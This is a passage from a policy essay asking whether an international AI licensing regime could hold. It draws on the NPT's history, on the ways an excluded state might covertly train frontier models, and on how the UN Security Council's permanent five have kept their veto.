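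Knopf finds that none of the arguments on either side holds everywhere. Regional rivalries make the arsenals of the five recognised nuclear powers irrelevant to some states, but not to India, whose rival China is one of the five. His earlier research on security guarantees also weakens the argument that disarmament would frighten allies into building their own weapons, because allies judge a guarantee more by their relationship with Washington than by the size of its arsenal. He thinks the strongest link between disarmament and nonproliferation is fairness, since people who believe the other side has broken a bargain may refuse to cooperate even when cooperating would serve their own interests. He expects progress on disarmament to help nonproliferation modestly, a judgement he bases on arguments and cases rather than a statistical estimate.

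This effect is easiest to see with stricter inspections. After inspectors found Iraq's secret programme in 1991, the IAEA wrote an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to places that governments have not declared. The protocol is voluntary, and about 140 states have accepted it, but Brazil and Egypt have not. Brazil's 2008 national defence strategy ruled out any new restrictions until the nuclear powers had made progress on their own disarmament. Egypt has long objected to taking on more duties while Israel stays outside the treaty. Neither seems to be building a bomb, but their refusals leave inspectors with weaker powers in two large countries and make it easier for a future cheat to refuse the protocol without standing out.

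The frustration also produced a second treaty. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids the weapons to every member. It took effect in January 2021, and more than 70 states have joined, none of them nuclear-armed. Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa led the campaign for negotiations. Brazil and South Africa once had weapons programmes, but none of the six has one now, and all six remain in the NPT. They responded to their resentment by demanding a stricter rule, although they are the countries where one would expect proliferation if resentment naturally led to it.

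### The 2026 Review Conference and Iran

NPT members meet roughly every five years to review the treaty, and all of them must agree to adopt a final document. They last adopted one in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). The conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row that failed to produce one. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the draft to a decision because he saw there was no consensus.

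The main obstacle was a sentence on Iran. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the draft said Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and complained that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites under IAEA inspection. Andrei Belousov, who led the Russian delegation, blamed Israel and the United States, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

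Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, observes that the last three review conferences each deadlocked over a single regional issue. At least one of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states was a party to each dispute, so the record does not show a revolt by the excluded states. In 2015 the United States, Britain and Canada blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to language about the Ukrainian nuclear power station it was occupying.

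The two classes still mattered in 2026. Negotiators removed a direct call on the United States and Russia to start talks on replacing New START, the treaty limiting their arsenals, which had expired in February. Geo News also reports that experts thought the NPT would survive, but with less legitimacy. Half a year later, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) still found members divided over disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses.

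Iran could become the second state to leave the NPT. Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reported that lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill in September 2026. In November, its *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026) reported that a senior lawmaker claimed the public wanted to leave. Press TV belongs to the Iranian state, so the report is better evidence of what officials want foreigners to hear than of public opinion. Later that month, the head of parliament's security committee said parliament could pass the law quickly once the country's leaders decided. The Foreign Ministry replied that they had not decided and that Iran would meet its obligations while it remained a member, according to the Russian news site Vestnik Kavkaza.

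Iranian arguments for leaving the NPT mix motives much as India's did. Gândul's *Iranul ia în calcul dezvoltarea bombei atomice*, a Romanian report, says that the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, called withdrawal necessary to deter attacks. Some members of parliament said instead that Iran had never received the civil technology the treaty promised. That complaint is decades old, but the United States and Israel bombed Iran shortly before the current debate, which suggests that security is the stronger motive. An excluded state can tolerate unequal rules for a long time if it feels safe, and the NPT does not promise its members protection from attack.

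### What carries over to AI

Supporters of a small licensed group have some reason for confidence from nuclear history. Most states accepted the NPT's inequality because they had no programme to give up, and the same would be true of most states that a licensing regime excluded. A few capable states would again be the difficult cases. South Korea, France, Britain, Canada and Israel, all within a year of the AI frontier, are in roughly the position of Sweden or West Germany in the 1960s. If Coe and Vaynman are right, the licensed group could press a few such states only if nearly all the others complied willingly.

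The United States and China would also have to cooperate as the United States and the Soviet Union did, each restraining its own partners. That is less likely now. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that growing great-power rivalry is eroding even the nuclear cooperation that supported the NPT.

The treaty's history also suggests that a regime should begin with strong inspection powers, since resentful members may refuse to add them later. Such resistance to new rules is a bigger problem for AI than for uranium. The amount of material needed for a bomb has stayed roughly the same since 1945, but a regime that limits training compute would have to tighten its limits every year or two as algorithms improve. Each time, excluded states could again ask what the licensed group had given up.

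The NPT's five nuclear-weapon states accepted a duty to negotiate towards disarmament, which is at least a formal answer to Singh's charge of apartheid, even if they have done little about it. The charge would apply with more force to Belfield's proposed allied partnership, whose members could continue to build better models with no promise to stop. The draft treaty that would ban frontier training for everyone avoids this difficulty, as does the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but unlike that treaty it could not work without the leading powers.

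Frontier AI also differs from nuclear weapons in how quickly others can catch up. France and China joined the NPT 22 years after it took effect. Governments could wait that long because building a bomb remained slow, expensive and, without enriched uranium or plutonium, impossible. Open-weight AI models have recently matched closed ones within about half a year.

The biggest difference is that nuclear technology has a usable, though far from perfect, line between civil and military purposes. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to about 5% for a power station or about 90% for a bomb. Nuclear Policy 101 (2021) argues that an earlier American programme of "peaceful" nuclear exports sped up proliferation, and credits the NPT with drawing attention to the connection. But inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, and producing electricity doesn't require weapons. A country could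 therefore renounce the bomb under Article II and keep its reactors under Article IV.

Frontier AI has no similar dividing point. A model that can repair a bank's software can also find ways to break into it, and developers use the same chips and much the same training for both. Regulators could forbid some uses or some specialised models, such as those for designing pathogens, but a ban on frontier training would block commercial uses along with dangerous ones. States would have to give up more than they did under the NPT, including technology they could use every day in hospitals and offices. Fewer of them would therefore probably accept a similar rule for AI than their restraint over the bomb suggests.

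South Korea abandoned its nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s under American pressure, but it kept its power stations and later sold reactors abroad. If it gave up training frontier AI models, it could still run and sell services based on other countries' models but could not sell frontier models of its own.

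## Whether an excluded state could build frontier AI in secret

To train a frontier model in secret, an excluded state would currently need tens of thousands of advanced chips, and very few such states could gather that many unnoticed. Hiding the training will become easier as it requires fewer chips, so some proposals rely on threats of sabotage as well as inspections.

### Reasons to try

Secrecy removes much of a frontier model's value. South Korea, for example, might want a model for its companies to sell, but they could hardly sell a secret one widely. A state with a commercial grievance would do better to bargain for a licence or leave the regime openly. A covert programme makes more sense for a government that wants AI for military planning, hacking or weapons research, or that fears losing access to foreign models. As with most nuclear programmes, the most likely motive is fear of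 a particular enemy.

A government would also weigh the penalty for being caught against the benefit of success, and a shorter project is less likely to be caught. Suppose, for illustration, that a secret project has a 30% chance of exposure each year. A four-year project would have a 24% chance of finishing undetected, so it would be worth starting only if the benefit of success were at least about three times the harm from punishment. A one-year project would have a 70% chance, so the benefit would need to be only about half the harm. Faster training would therefore tempt more states to cheat.

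The punishment would also hurt some states more than others. South Korea could lose export markets, chip supplies and American goodwill, whereas North Korea is already under heavy sanctions and has less to lose.

### Chips, power and people

Chips are the main obstacle. Fithian estimated that GPT-6 Astra required more than 100,000 of them for four to six months. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 Nvidia H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which many countries could supply. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* suggests that even a national project in the United States would run short of chips before electricity.

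Most excluded states could not make the chips themselves. *How to Catch a GPU* judges a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex. A state would therefore have to smuggle chips in or divert ones it had bought lawfully.

Large-scale smuggling is possible. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip.) The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because indictments and press reports account for only about 300,000 and nobody knows how much smuggling went unnoticed. The central assumption is that investigators detected a quarter of the smuggling.

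China is a poor guide to what a smaller country could do. Journalists found dozens of dealers in China, where selling the banned chips is legal. The chips were spread among many buyers, so the total does not show that anyone built a single hidden cluster of that size. A small state would also struggle to import so many chips unnoticed. If it needed ten shipments and each had an independent 25% chance of exposure, the chance that all ten stayed secret would be about 6%. But exposure might come too late, since investigators often learn of a shipment after the chips have arrived.

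The project would also need experienced researchers and engineers, any of whom might talk. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human sources, such as spies, whistleblowers and people interviewed by international inspectors, as a highly feasible way to look for secret work. It estimates that governments could be ready to use them within a year.

### Who could build and who could only buy or steal

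Excluded states differ greatly in what they could attempt. Roughly, they fall into these groups:

| States | Advantages | Main obstacle | Most plausible course |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, if an allied regime excluded it | Its own developers, data centres and chipmakers | Less advanced chips than American companies have | Build openly |
| South Korea, France, Britain, Canada, Israel | Developers within a year of the frontier | Dependence on American chips | Bargain for a licence, perhaps keeping a team in reserve |
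| United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | Money and energy | Dependence on American chips and foreign expertise | Buy access |
| Russia | Scientists and skilled intelligence services | Few advanced chips | Steal a model or adapt a published one |
| Iran, North Korea | Strong security motives | Very few advanced chips | Steal a model or adapt a published one |
| Most others, such as Kenya and Peru | Little that would help a secret project | Chips, specialists and money | Buy access or use published models |

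The second group has the best chance of running a secret programme but a lot to lose. Its members could keep their engineers together on permitted work and start a frontier run only if the regime collapsed. That would be legal and probably more attractive than cheating.

Stealing a model costs less than building one, but most countries would still be unable to steal the best-protected models. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes the most capable cyber-espionage organisations as having more than 1,000 staff, who can use government computers and legal protection to run operations for years. A state that stole a model would also need chips to run it, and might not learn how to make the next one.

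### How large a hidden project could be

Finding a hidden cluster is harder than watching a declared one. *How to Catch a GPU* compares three tasks: stopping cheating at known sites, tracking new chips, and finding existing undeclared chips. It predicts that the third will fail first as training gets cheaper.

Satellite images reliably reveal unconcealed data centres above about 10 MW, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s. In the test behind this figure, a computer program searching the images found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. If a state tried to hide a cluster, inspectors could not rule out one of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

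Sales records give a rough upper limit on how many chips a state could hide. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. It cautions that the 10,000 figure rests on a single public study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

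The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. Its plan for an American and Chinese pause, Plan A, depends on finding nearly all existing chips. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that governments could track down 98.5% of them, since most are in enormous data centres and customer records would lead to others. Out of 20.2 million chips, the remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000, three times the number Fithian gives for Astra, though presumably not all in one country.

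Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, by AI 2040's own assessment, many of the systems needed for verification do not exist yet.

A hidden project would also have to keep up with the declared ones. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argues that a project using smuggled chips could not keep up. According to a reply in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, this is because a secret project can copy other people's algorithms but not their chips. Plan A would therefore hold back algorithmic progress but let declared projects keep adding compute.

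An unequal regime has one advantage over an equal ban. If licensed companies keep improving their models, a small secret project falls further behind them, whereas under a ban even a slow project might eventually take the lead. But an excluded government that watches its rivals pull ahead also has more reason to start a secret project.

Members of the licensed group could cheat too, and on a larger scale. The same discussion gives a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project under Plan A, before allowing for the chance of detection. Only a state with a very large stock of chips, such as the United States or China, could divert that many. Excluded states would therefore have good reason to ask to send their own inspectors to both countries.

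### Cheaper training and published models

At the middle of Fithian's range, a run on the scale of Astra's needs 100,000 chips for five months. A smaller cluster of the same chips would take proportionally longer, but better algorithms would shorten that time. The best guess cited earlier was that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, with twofold as a cautious alternative.

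| Size of hidden cluster | Time needed now | In one year, if the need halves | In one year, if it falls tenfold | In two years, if it falls tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips | 42 years | 21 years | 4 years | 5 months |
| 10,000 chips | 4 years | 2 years | 5 months | 2 weeks |
| 100,000 chips | 5 months | 11 weeks | 2 weeks | Under 2 days |

These times cover only the main run, not the experiments before it. The resulting model would also no longer be at the frontier, though it might still give the state a capability it wanted, such as breaking into power grids.

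Better chips would also make hidden sites harder to spot. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that performance per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year. After five years at that rate, a cluster as powerful as 100,000 H100s would draw about 12 MW instead of 130 MW, close to the size at which satellites start to miss data centers. The state would first have to get the new chips, so tracking them from the factory would still help. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that inspections become less effective as developers get better at training one model across many small clusters.

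A state that started from a published model would need less compute still. At 40% of their rated speed, 1,000 H100s would reach the draft treaty's limit on further training of an existing model in about three days, and its limit for new models in about a month. This helps explain why the treaty's drafters want to register even very small clusters.

An excluded state that built on a model with published weights would start about half a year behind the frontier. It might not catch up, because it would have to match the leading companies' heavy spending on post-training. A ban on publishing weights would deny it newer models, but it could keep any it had already downloaded.

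### Mutual assured AI malfunction

If inspectors cannot be sure of finding or stopping a dangerous project, rival governments could threaten to wreck it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers.

Their argument is mainly about great powers. Suppose the United States tries to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. If it loses control of the AI, China is in danger. If it keeps control, it could dominate China. Either way, China has reason to sabotage the project before it is finished, and the United States has the same reason to stop a Chinese one. If both governments understand this, neither should try. The responses could escalate in five steps:

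1. spying on the project
2. covert sabotage of its training runs
3. open cyberattacks on its data centres or power plants
4. physical attacks on those sites
5. wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI

Hendrycks and his co-authors think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a government could protect its project by building underground, because construction would take three to five times as long as for an ordinary data centre and leave the project open to sabotage in the meantime. To avoid accidental wars, they want governments to agree in advance on what each step means, build large data centres far from cities and allow inspections that separate dangerous projects from everyday AI services.

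The strategy's nonproliferation strand aims to deny terrorists and small pariah states, whose behaviour is harder to predict, the means to build dangerous AI. Sellers of advanced chips would need a licence naming the recipient, officials would check that the chips stayed with that recipient, and chips could disable themselves if moved to an unauthorised country. Developers would guard their weights against terrorists and disloyal staff, and governments would agree to ban the release of models as capable as expert virologists. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible to keep weights safe from the most capable states, so they accept that a superpower might steal them.

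France and Brazil fit neither part of this strategy well. They are not superpowers making a bid for dominance, and they are not pariahs.

The argument also supports a small licensed group less than it may seem to. Its proponents reject an American monopoly on advanced AI because China would probably attack the project. An allied partnership that excluded China would face the same threat. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report claiming that a $20,000 attack could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year. Outsiders cannot easily check this because the published version of the report leaves out the details. If the claim is right, smaller states might also be able to threaten such a project, and a regime that concentrated frontier training at a few sites would give every resentful state a short list of valuable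 targets.

### Objections to deterrence by sabotage

The threat of sabotage is a weaker deterrent than the threat of nuclear retaliation, because retaliation would destroy the attacker's country, while sabotage mostly delays a project. A government whose secret training run fails has lost money and time but is otherwise about where it would have been had it never tried. The deterrent is much stronger if exposure also brings sanctions or military attack.

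Deterrence also depends on finding the project. Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellites to find undeclared data centres easily, but the results in *How to Catch a GPU* support this only for large ones. Even after finding a site, a rival would have to decide when the work had become intolerable, which is difficult because AI improves gradually, without an event as obvious as a nuclear test.

Friedman's political objection to Plan A also applies here. Monitoring can detect a broken promise, but it gives a state no reason to keep its promise when its leaders or the balance of power change. Each side must also trust the other not to use inspections for spying. That is hard when the inspecting side is threatening sabotage, because whatever it learns about a data centre would help it choose a target. At the 2026 nuclear conference, Iran complained about attacks on sites under international inspection.

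Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that AI systems could inspect a site and report only whether it complied. This might protect trade secrets, but the owner would still have to disclose the site's location.

### Whether excluded states would accept enforcement by force

Excluded states would probably regard some penalties as lawful and others as aggression. Governments often restrict exports for security reasons. A state can consent to inspections and sanctions by joining a treaty, but the treaty does not bind states that have not joined.

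The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. Training a model is not an armed attack. The licensed group could argue that self-defence would come too late once superintelligence existed, but lawyers disagree about whether a state may strike first even when an attack is imminent, and a training run might be years from harming anyone. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. The law on cyber sabotage is less settled, because governments dispute when it amounts to force.

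States without a vote could also object that the same few governments would set the limit, decide who had broken it and carry out the attack, while their own companies went on training better models. A ban that applied equally to all states would resolve only the last part of this objection.

The threat of punishment would probably deter some states and drive others further into secrecy. If Miller's findings on nuclear sanctions carry over, the threat would deter states that depend on the United States, such as South Korea and probably the Gulf states. A government that already expects an attack may instead expand its work in secret, as Iraq did with its nuclear program after the Osirak bombing.

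For now, the regime might slow a project and make it more likely to leak even by driving it into hiding. A state that used 10,000 chips instead of 100,000 to avoid attention would need ten times as long for the same training run, which would give its staff more time to reveal the project. Once training took a tenth of the computation, the smaller cluster could finish in the original time, and governments that feared attack would still have a reason to keep inspectors out.

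Rodriguez and Cox report that, under Plan A, Kokotajlo wants other companies and countries to catch up with the frontier while research is public and progress is slower. This would give excluded states less reason to build frontier AI in secret, because they could reach the frontier legally. But the licensed group would have to give up its exclusive right to train the best models.

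## How the Security Council's permanent five have kept their privileges

States rarely give up exclusive rights granted by treaty. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have had permanent seats and a veto on the UN Security Council since 1945 and have never had to share either with a sixth state. Most of what other governments say publicly about the Council is critical, but the arrangement has lasted, partly because nobody can change it without the consent of all five. The other states have also never agreed on who should join the five, and the UN gives them enough reasons to remain members.

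### The bargain of 1945

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain designed the Council while still fighting the Second World War. They agreed on an outline in Washington in 1944 and on the veto at Yalta in February 1945. President Roosevelt's support was the main reason China received a permanent seat, and Churchill's was the main reason France did. When about fifty governments met in San Francisco in April 1945 to write the UN Charter, the great powers treated these points as settled.

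Many smaller states disliked the veto. Australia's foreign minister, Herbert Evatt, led a failed attempt to amend the draft Charter so that the five could not veto peaceful efforts to settle disputes. Tom Connally, a senator in the American delegation, tore up a copy of the draft in front of the other delegates and told them that defeating the veto would do the same to the organisation.

The great powers' threat to stay out worked because other states remembered the League of Nations, which the United States never joined and which Germany and Japan left in 1933. An organisation that the great powers could block looked better than one they refused to join. The veto also had a respectable justification, since without it the Council might vote to use force against a great power and start another world war.

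The smaller states did get the chance to compete for elected seats on the Council and one vote each in the General Assembly. The Charter also required the Assembly to consider, in its tenth year, whether to hold a conference to review the whole document. In 1955 the Assembly decided to hold one at an appropriate time, but it still has not done so.

### Articles 27 and 108

Under Article 27, a Council resolution on anything except procedure needs nine of the 15 votes, including those of all five permanent members. In practice, an abstention by a permanent member doesn't block a resolution, but a vote against does. On 30 October 2026, an American draft on Western Sahara won 11 votes, with three abstentions, but failed because Russia voted against it. Russia's own draft, which would have kept the UN mission there for another year, won three votes. According to The Rio Times' *Russia Faces UN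 Assembly Over Sahara Veto*, this left the mission without a mandate, and local reports said a small UN team was starting to wind it down.

Infobae's *La cumbre entre Trump, Xi y Putin y la reforma de la ONU* (2026) counts about 332 vetoes up to November 2026: 164 by the Soviet Union and Russia, 95 by the United States, 32 by Britain, 23 by China and 18 by France. Fewer drafts were blocked, because two or three members sometimes veto the same one. Britain and France have not cast a veto since 1989, though neither has offered to give up the power.

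Article 108 of the UN Charter lets each permanent member block any change to the veto. An amendment needs a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly and then ratification by two-thirds of the members (129 of today's 193), including all five permanent ones, as the United Nations' *Chapter XVIII* sets out. France alone could therefore stop an amendment to abolish the veto, even if the other 192 members ratified it. A review conference would not get around this, because its proposals would need the same ratifications.

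The Council has grown only once. In December 1963, after decolonisation had more than doubled the UN's membership, the Assembly voted to add four elected seats, which took the total from 11 to 15. Of the permanent five, only China voted in favour, but all five ratified the change, which took effect on 31 August 1965 (United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27 and 61 of the Charter*). The five evidently gave way to pressure when they had little to lose.

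The permanent five lost little voting power when the Council was enlarged, according to a measure that Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik devised in 1954. In this measure, members join a coalition one at a time, in random order, until it has enough votes to pass a resolution. A member's power is the share of possible orders in which its vote completes the winning coalition. If every resolution needs the support of all five permanent members, the six elected members of the old Council together had 1.3% of the power and the ten elected members of the new one have 1.9%, so the five's combined share fell only from 98.7% to 98.1%. Each elected member has slightly less power than before. The measure exaggerates the imbalance, since permanent members often abstain, but the enlargement clearly did more to share out seats than to share out power.

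The Soviet Union's privileges survived its dissolution. On 24 December 1991, President Boris Yeltsin wrote to the UN that Russia would continue the Soviet Union's membership, including its place on the Council. The General Assembly never voted on this, a former Ukrainian diplomat told VOA's Ukrainian service, and the Charter still names the Soviet Union. At a conference in New York on 1 December 2026, a supporter of Ukraine's campaign against the Russian veto proposed that Ukraine claim the seat as another successor state. The claim looks unlikely to succeed because other governments have treated Russia as a permanent member for 35 years.

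### Rival explanations

Article 108 explains why opponents can't abolish the privileges, but not why other states still heed the Council's decisions. The Council has no army and relies on those states to supply troops and enforce sanctions. If they stopped cooperating, the five would keep their vetoes, but the Council could do very little.

The political scientist Ian Hurd argues in *Legitimacy, Power, and the Symbolic Life of the UN Security Council* (2002) that the Charter gives the Council vast formal powers without the means to carry them out, so its power depends on how much other states respect its authority. That respect makes association with the Council valuable, and states compete to get their concerns on its agenda, win seats and take part in peacekeeping. India, one of the Council's sharpest critics, has served eight elected terms and began campaigning in July 2026 for a ninth,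 according to Business Standard's *UNSC reform process cannot be held hostage by divisive interests*. A seat can also bring aid and favours from governments that want the holder's vote, so the campaign does not prove that India values the seat as a symbol.

Erik Voeten describes the Council as an "elite pact" that helps governments coordinate, whether or not they think it fair. No single state can punish the United States for an excessive use of force, but several might together if they agreed on what counted as excessive. A Council vote gives them a common answer. If the Council approves a war, other governments can treat the war as within accepted limits, and if it refuses, they know that others are likely to resist too. The pact works only if the most powerful states belong to it, which would explain why their privileges survive.

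The excluded states' own divisions offer a simpler explanation, because a reform that never gets two-thirds of the Assembly never reaches the five. Different evidence would support each of these accounts:

| Explanation | Why the five keep their position | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The lock | No amendment can pass without them | Most states ratify a reform and one of the five blocks it |
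| Symbolic authority | Other states value the Council's approval | States stop complying when they come to think its decisions unfair |
| Pact among powers | Governments need a shared limit on the use of force | Approval matters even to states that dislike the procedure, but matters less when the great powers split |
| Divided outsiders | Other states cannot agree on a replacement | Reforms fail before they reach the five |

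The permanent members' veto over Charter amendments has never been decisively tested, because no plan for new permanent seats has reached ratification. The case of Libya gives better support to the explanation based on the Council's symbolic authority. In 1992 the Council imposed sanctions to make Libya hand over two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland. Libya argued that they would not get a fair trial in Britain or the United States and proposed a neutral country. In 1998 African governments resolved to stop observing the sanctions unless the dispute was settled, and within months the United States and Britain accepted a trial in the Netherlands. They could have used their vetoes to keep the sanctions formally in force, but the sanctions would have had less effect once Libya's neighbours ignored them.

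The Iraq war is harder to interpret. In 2003 the United States and Britain sought the Council's approval for the invasion, failed to get it and invaded anyway. Several allies refused to take part, perhaps because they respected the Council's authority, or perhaps because they took the split among the great powers as a sign that the war went too far. To test Hurd's account against Voeten's, researchers would need cases in which the great powers agreed but most other states thought the decision unfair. If those states cooperated anyway, Voeten's account would look stronger. Both accounts may be partly right. Hurd's *The UN Security Council and the International Rule of Law* attributes the Council's practical power to a combination of law, political legitimacy and the interests of powerful states.

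### What governments say about the Council

The best systematic evidence on how governments regard the Council comes from *The Legitimacy of the UN Security Council* (Binder and Heupel, 2015). Binder and Heupel studied the General Assembly's yearly debates on the Council's report, taking every third debate from 1991 to 2009, seven in all, in which 117 states spoke at least once. They coded every judgement of the Council as positive or negative and sorted the judgements into 12 topics under three headings: whether the Council kept to its legal mandate, how it made decisions, and how well it performed. They counted a complaint that a speaker repeated within a debate only once, so that long speeches did not outweigh short ones.

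Of 1,531 judgements, 1,123 (73%) were negative. Procedure accounted for 65% of the negative judgements, performance for 24% and the legal mandate for 11%. It would be easy to conclude that states think the Council performs well but decides unfairly. However, procedure also accounted for 62% of the praise, because governments simply talked about it most. The share of judgements that were negative gives a different picture:

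| Subject | Negative | Positive | Share negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All procedure** | 731 | 252 | 74% |
| Dominance by great powers | 115 | 6 | 95% |
| Participation in decisions | 212 | 14 | 94% |
| Accountability | 175 | 73 | 71% |
| Transparency | 229 | 159 | 59% |
| **All performance** | 268 | 131 | 67% |
| **Legal mandate** | 124 | 25 | 83% |

Governments rated the Council's performance only slightly better than its procedures, and their ratings varied more between different aspects of procedure. The Council had started to brief non-members after closed meetings, and governments gave it a good deal of credit for transparency. They gave it almost none on participation or great-power dominance, which the five's privileges largely determine. Governments would probably also give a licensing body credit for explaining its decisions well, but go on objecting to their exclusion.

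These governments' views differ from those of the citizens in Dellmuth and colleagues' survey, among whom an equal say did least to raise confidence in international organisations. Governments would decide whether to join a licensing regime, so their complaints matter more here. Some of those complaints are self-interested. Binder and Heupel found that undemocratic governments called for more democratic procedures at the UN even more than democracies did, presumably because they wanted more influence. States with a seat on the Council, even a temporary one, were less critical than those without.

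Diplomats with a grievance were also more likely to speak in the debate than those who were content, so 73% probably overstates the discontent. Positive judgements rose from 22% in 1991 to 36% in 2003, fell to 19% in 2006 and recovered slightly to 23% in 2009, so there was no steady decline.

The speeches give Voeten's account little support. Only three of the 1,531 judgements criticised the Council for failing to restrain great powers, and none praised it for restraining them. But a pact could work without diplomats mentioning it, and Binder and Heupel do not claim to have tested his theory directly. Their evidence shows more clearly that governments can condemn an institution for decades and remain members. In 2002 Zimbabwe called the Council's structure "global apartheid", much as Jaswant Singh had described the NPT, but it stayed in the UN.

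### Protest without leaving

States that could not remove the veto have tried to work around it. In 1950, after the Soviet Union had blocked action on the Korean War, the United States backed a resolution called Uniting for Peace. Under it, if a veto stops the Council from acting against a threat to peace, the General Assembly can meet in emergency session. The Assembly can then recommend measures, including force, but it cannot order anyone to carry them out.

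During the Suez crisis of 1956, Britain and France vetoed calls for a ceasefire in Egypt, which they were about to attack. The General Assembly then took up the issue, demanded a ceasefire and created the UN's first armed peacekeeping force. Britain and France withdrew, although American financial pressure probably did more than the Assembly to persuade them. In March 2022 the Assembly used the same procedure to demand that Russia leave Ukraine. The resolution passed with 141 votes in favor, but Russia did not withdraw. Assembly action after a veto seems to succeed when a great power is willing to enforce it.

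Since April 2022 the Assembly has also had to meet within ten working days of any veto, and it invites the state responsible to speak first. On 1 October 2026 it discussed a Chinese and Russian veto concerning a panel of experts on sanctions against Iran. According to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026), the Chinese delegate blamed the United States at that meeting for leaving the 2015 nuclear deal and attacking Iran during negotiations. The Assembly scheduled its debate on the Western Sahara veto for 10 November.

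India's ambassador, Parvathaneni Harish, thinks the rule has not made the five more careful with their vetoes, and points to the large number cast since 2022 (IANS's *India decries 'disguised, de facto veto' preventing UNSC reform advancing* (2026)). That isn't conclusive, because these years also brought wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, and there might have been still more vetoes without the rule. But a debate that cannot overturn a veto puts little pressure on a government that is happy to defend its vote in public.

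Negotiations on changing the Council itself have made even less progress. In 2005 Brazil, Germany, India and Japan campaigned together for permanent seats. They tried to argue in terms that opponents would find hard to reject, but Binder and Heupel's *Rising Powers, UN Security Council Reform, and the Failure of Rhetorical Coercion* concludes that this persuaded neither the permanent members nor the wider UN. Formal negotiations followed, and on 28 July 2026, after 17 rounds without a result, the Assembly extended them into another session.

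States without permanent seats want incompatible reforms. India wants more permanent seats and insists that new holders get the veto, so it is asking to share the privilege rather than abolish it. ABC News' *A (permanent) seat at the table of power* (2026) reports that African leaders demanded permanent seats again in September. A group that includes Italy, Pakistan, Canada and Türkiye would expand the Council to 27 members without adding any permanent ones, according to Free Press Journal's *UNSC Reform Cannot Remain Hostage To Interests Of A Select Few Nations*. Pakistan does not want India to have a permanent seat, and Italy has long resisted one for Germany. The group has used procedure to stop negotiations over a text from starting. China also insists on consensus, which lets any opponent block reform, a power the Charter does not give every state.

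In 2026 Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said that several options for reform were on the table for the first time, but that agreement among the permanent five was "not really realistic" (Louis 2026, *UNGA President sees some progress towards UNSC reform*). That November a Russian foreign ministry official told the news agency TASS that Moscow would never accept limits on the veto for any reason (Soha, *Quan chức Nga nói gì về đề xuất*). Later that month Trump, Xi and Putin called for UN reform at their summit in Shenzhen, but their declaration did not mention the Security Council.

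### What an AI regime would lack

The Council's history suggests that the founders of a licensing regime could keep their privileges for a long time. If they made every amendment require their consent, as the five did in 1945, excluded states could not vote the privileges away. Those states would probably quarrel over who deserved the next licence. Japan might oppose a licence for South Korea, much as Italy opposes a permanent seat for Germany. But the veto's survival for 81 years does not show that other states have accepted it, and a licensing regime would depend more on their cooperation than the Council does.

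Besides its relationship with the Council, a state that left the UN would lose its vote in the Assembly, much of the help it gets from UN agencies and a forum in which nearly every government treats it as an equal. Indonesia is the only state that has ever announced it was leaving. It did so in January 1965, because Malaysia had taken an elected seat on the Council, and was back by September 1966. A licensing body would offer fewer benefits, chiefly safety and access to AI. States that left would still benefit from the safety, and they might get AI from another supplier.

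The Council also places few daily burdens on most states. It does not forbid Brazil or Japan to have an army, and it imposes sanctions on only a few countries at a time. A ban on frontier training would deprive South Korea or Canada of sales and skilled jobs every year, so their resentment would be more likely to lead them to leave.

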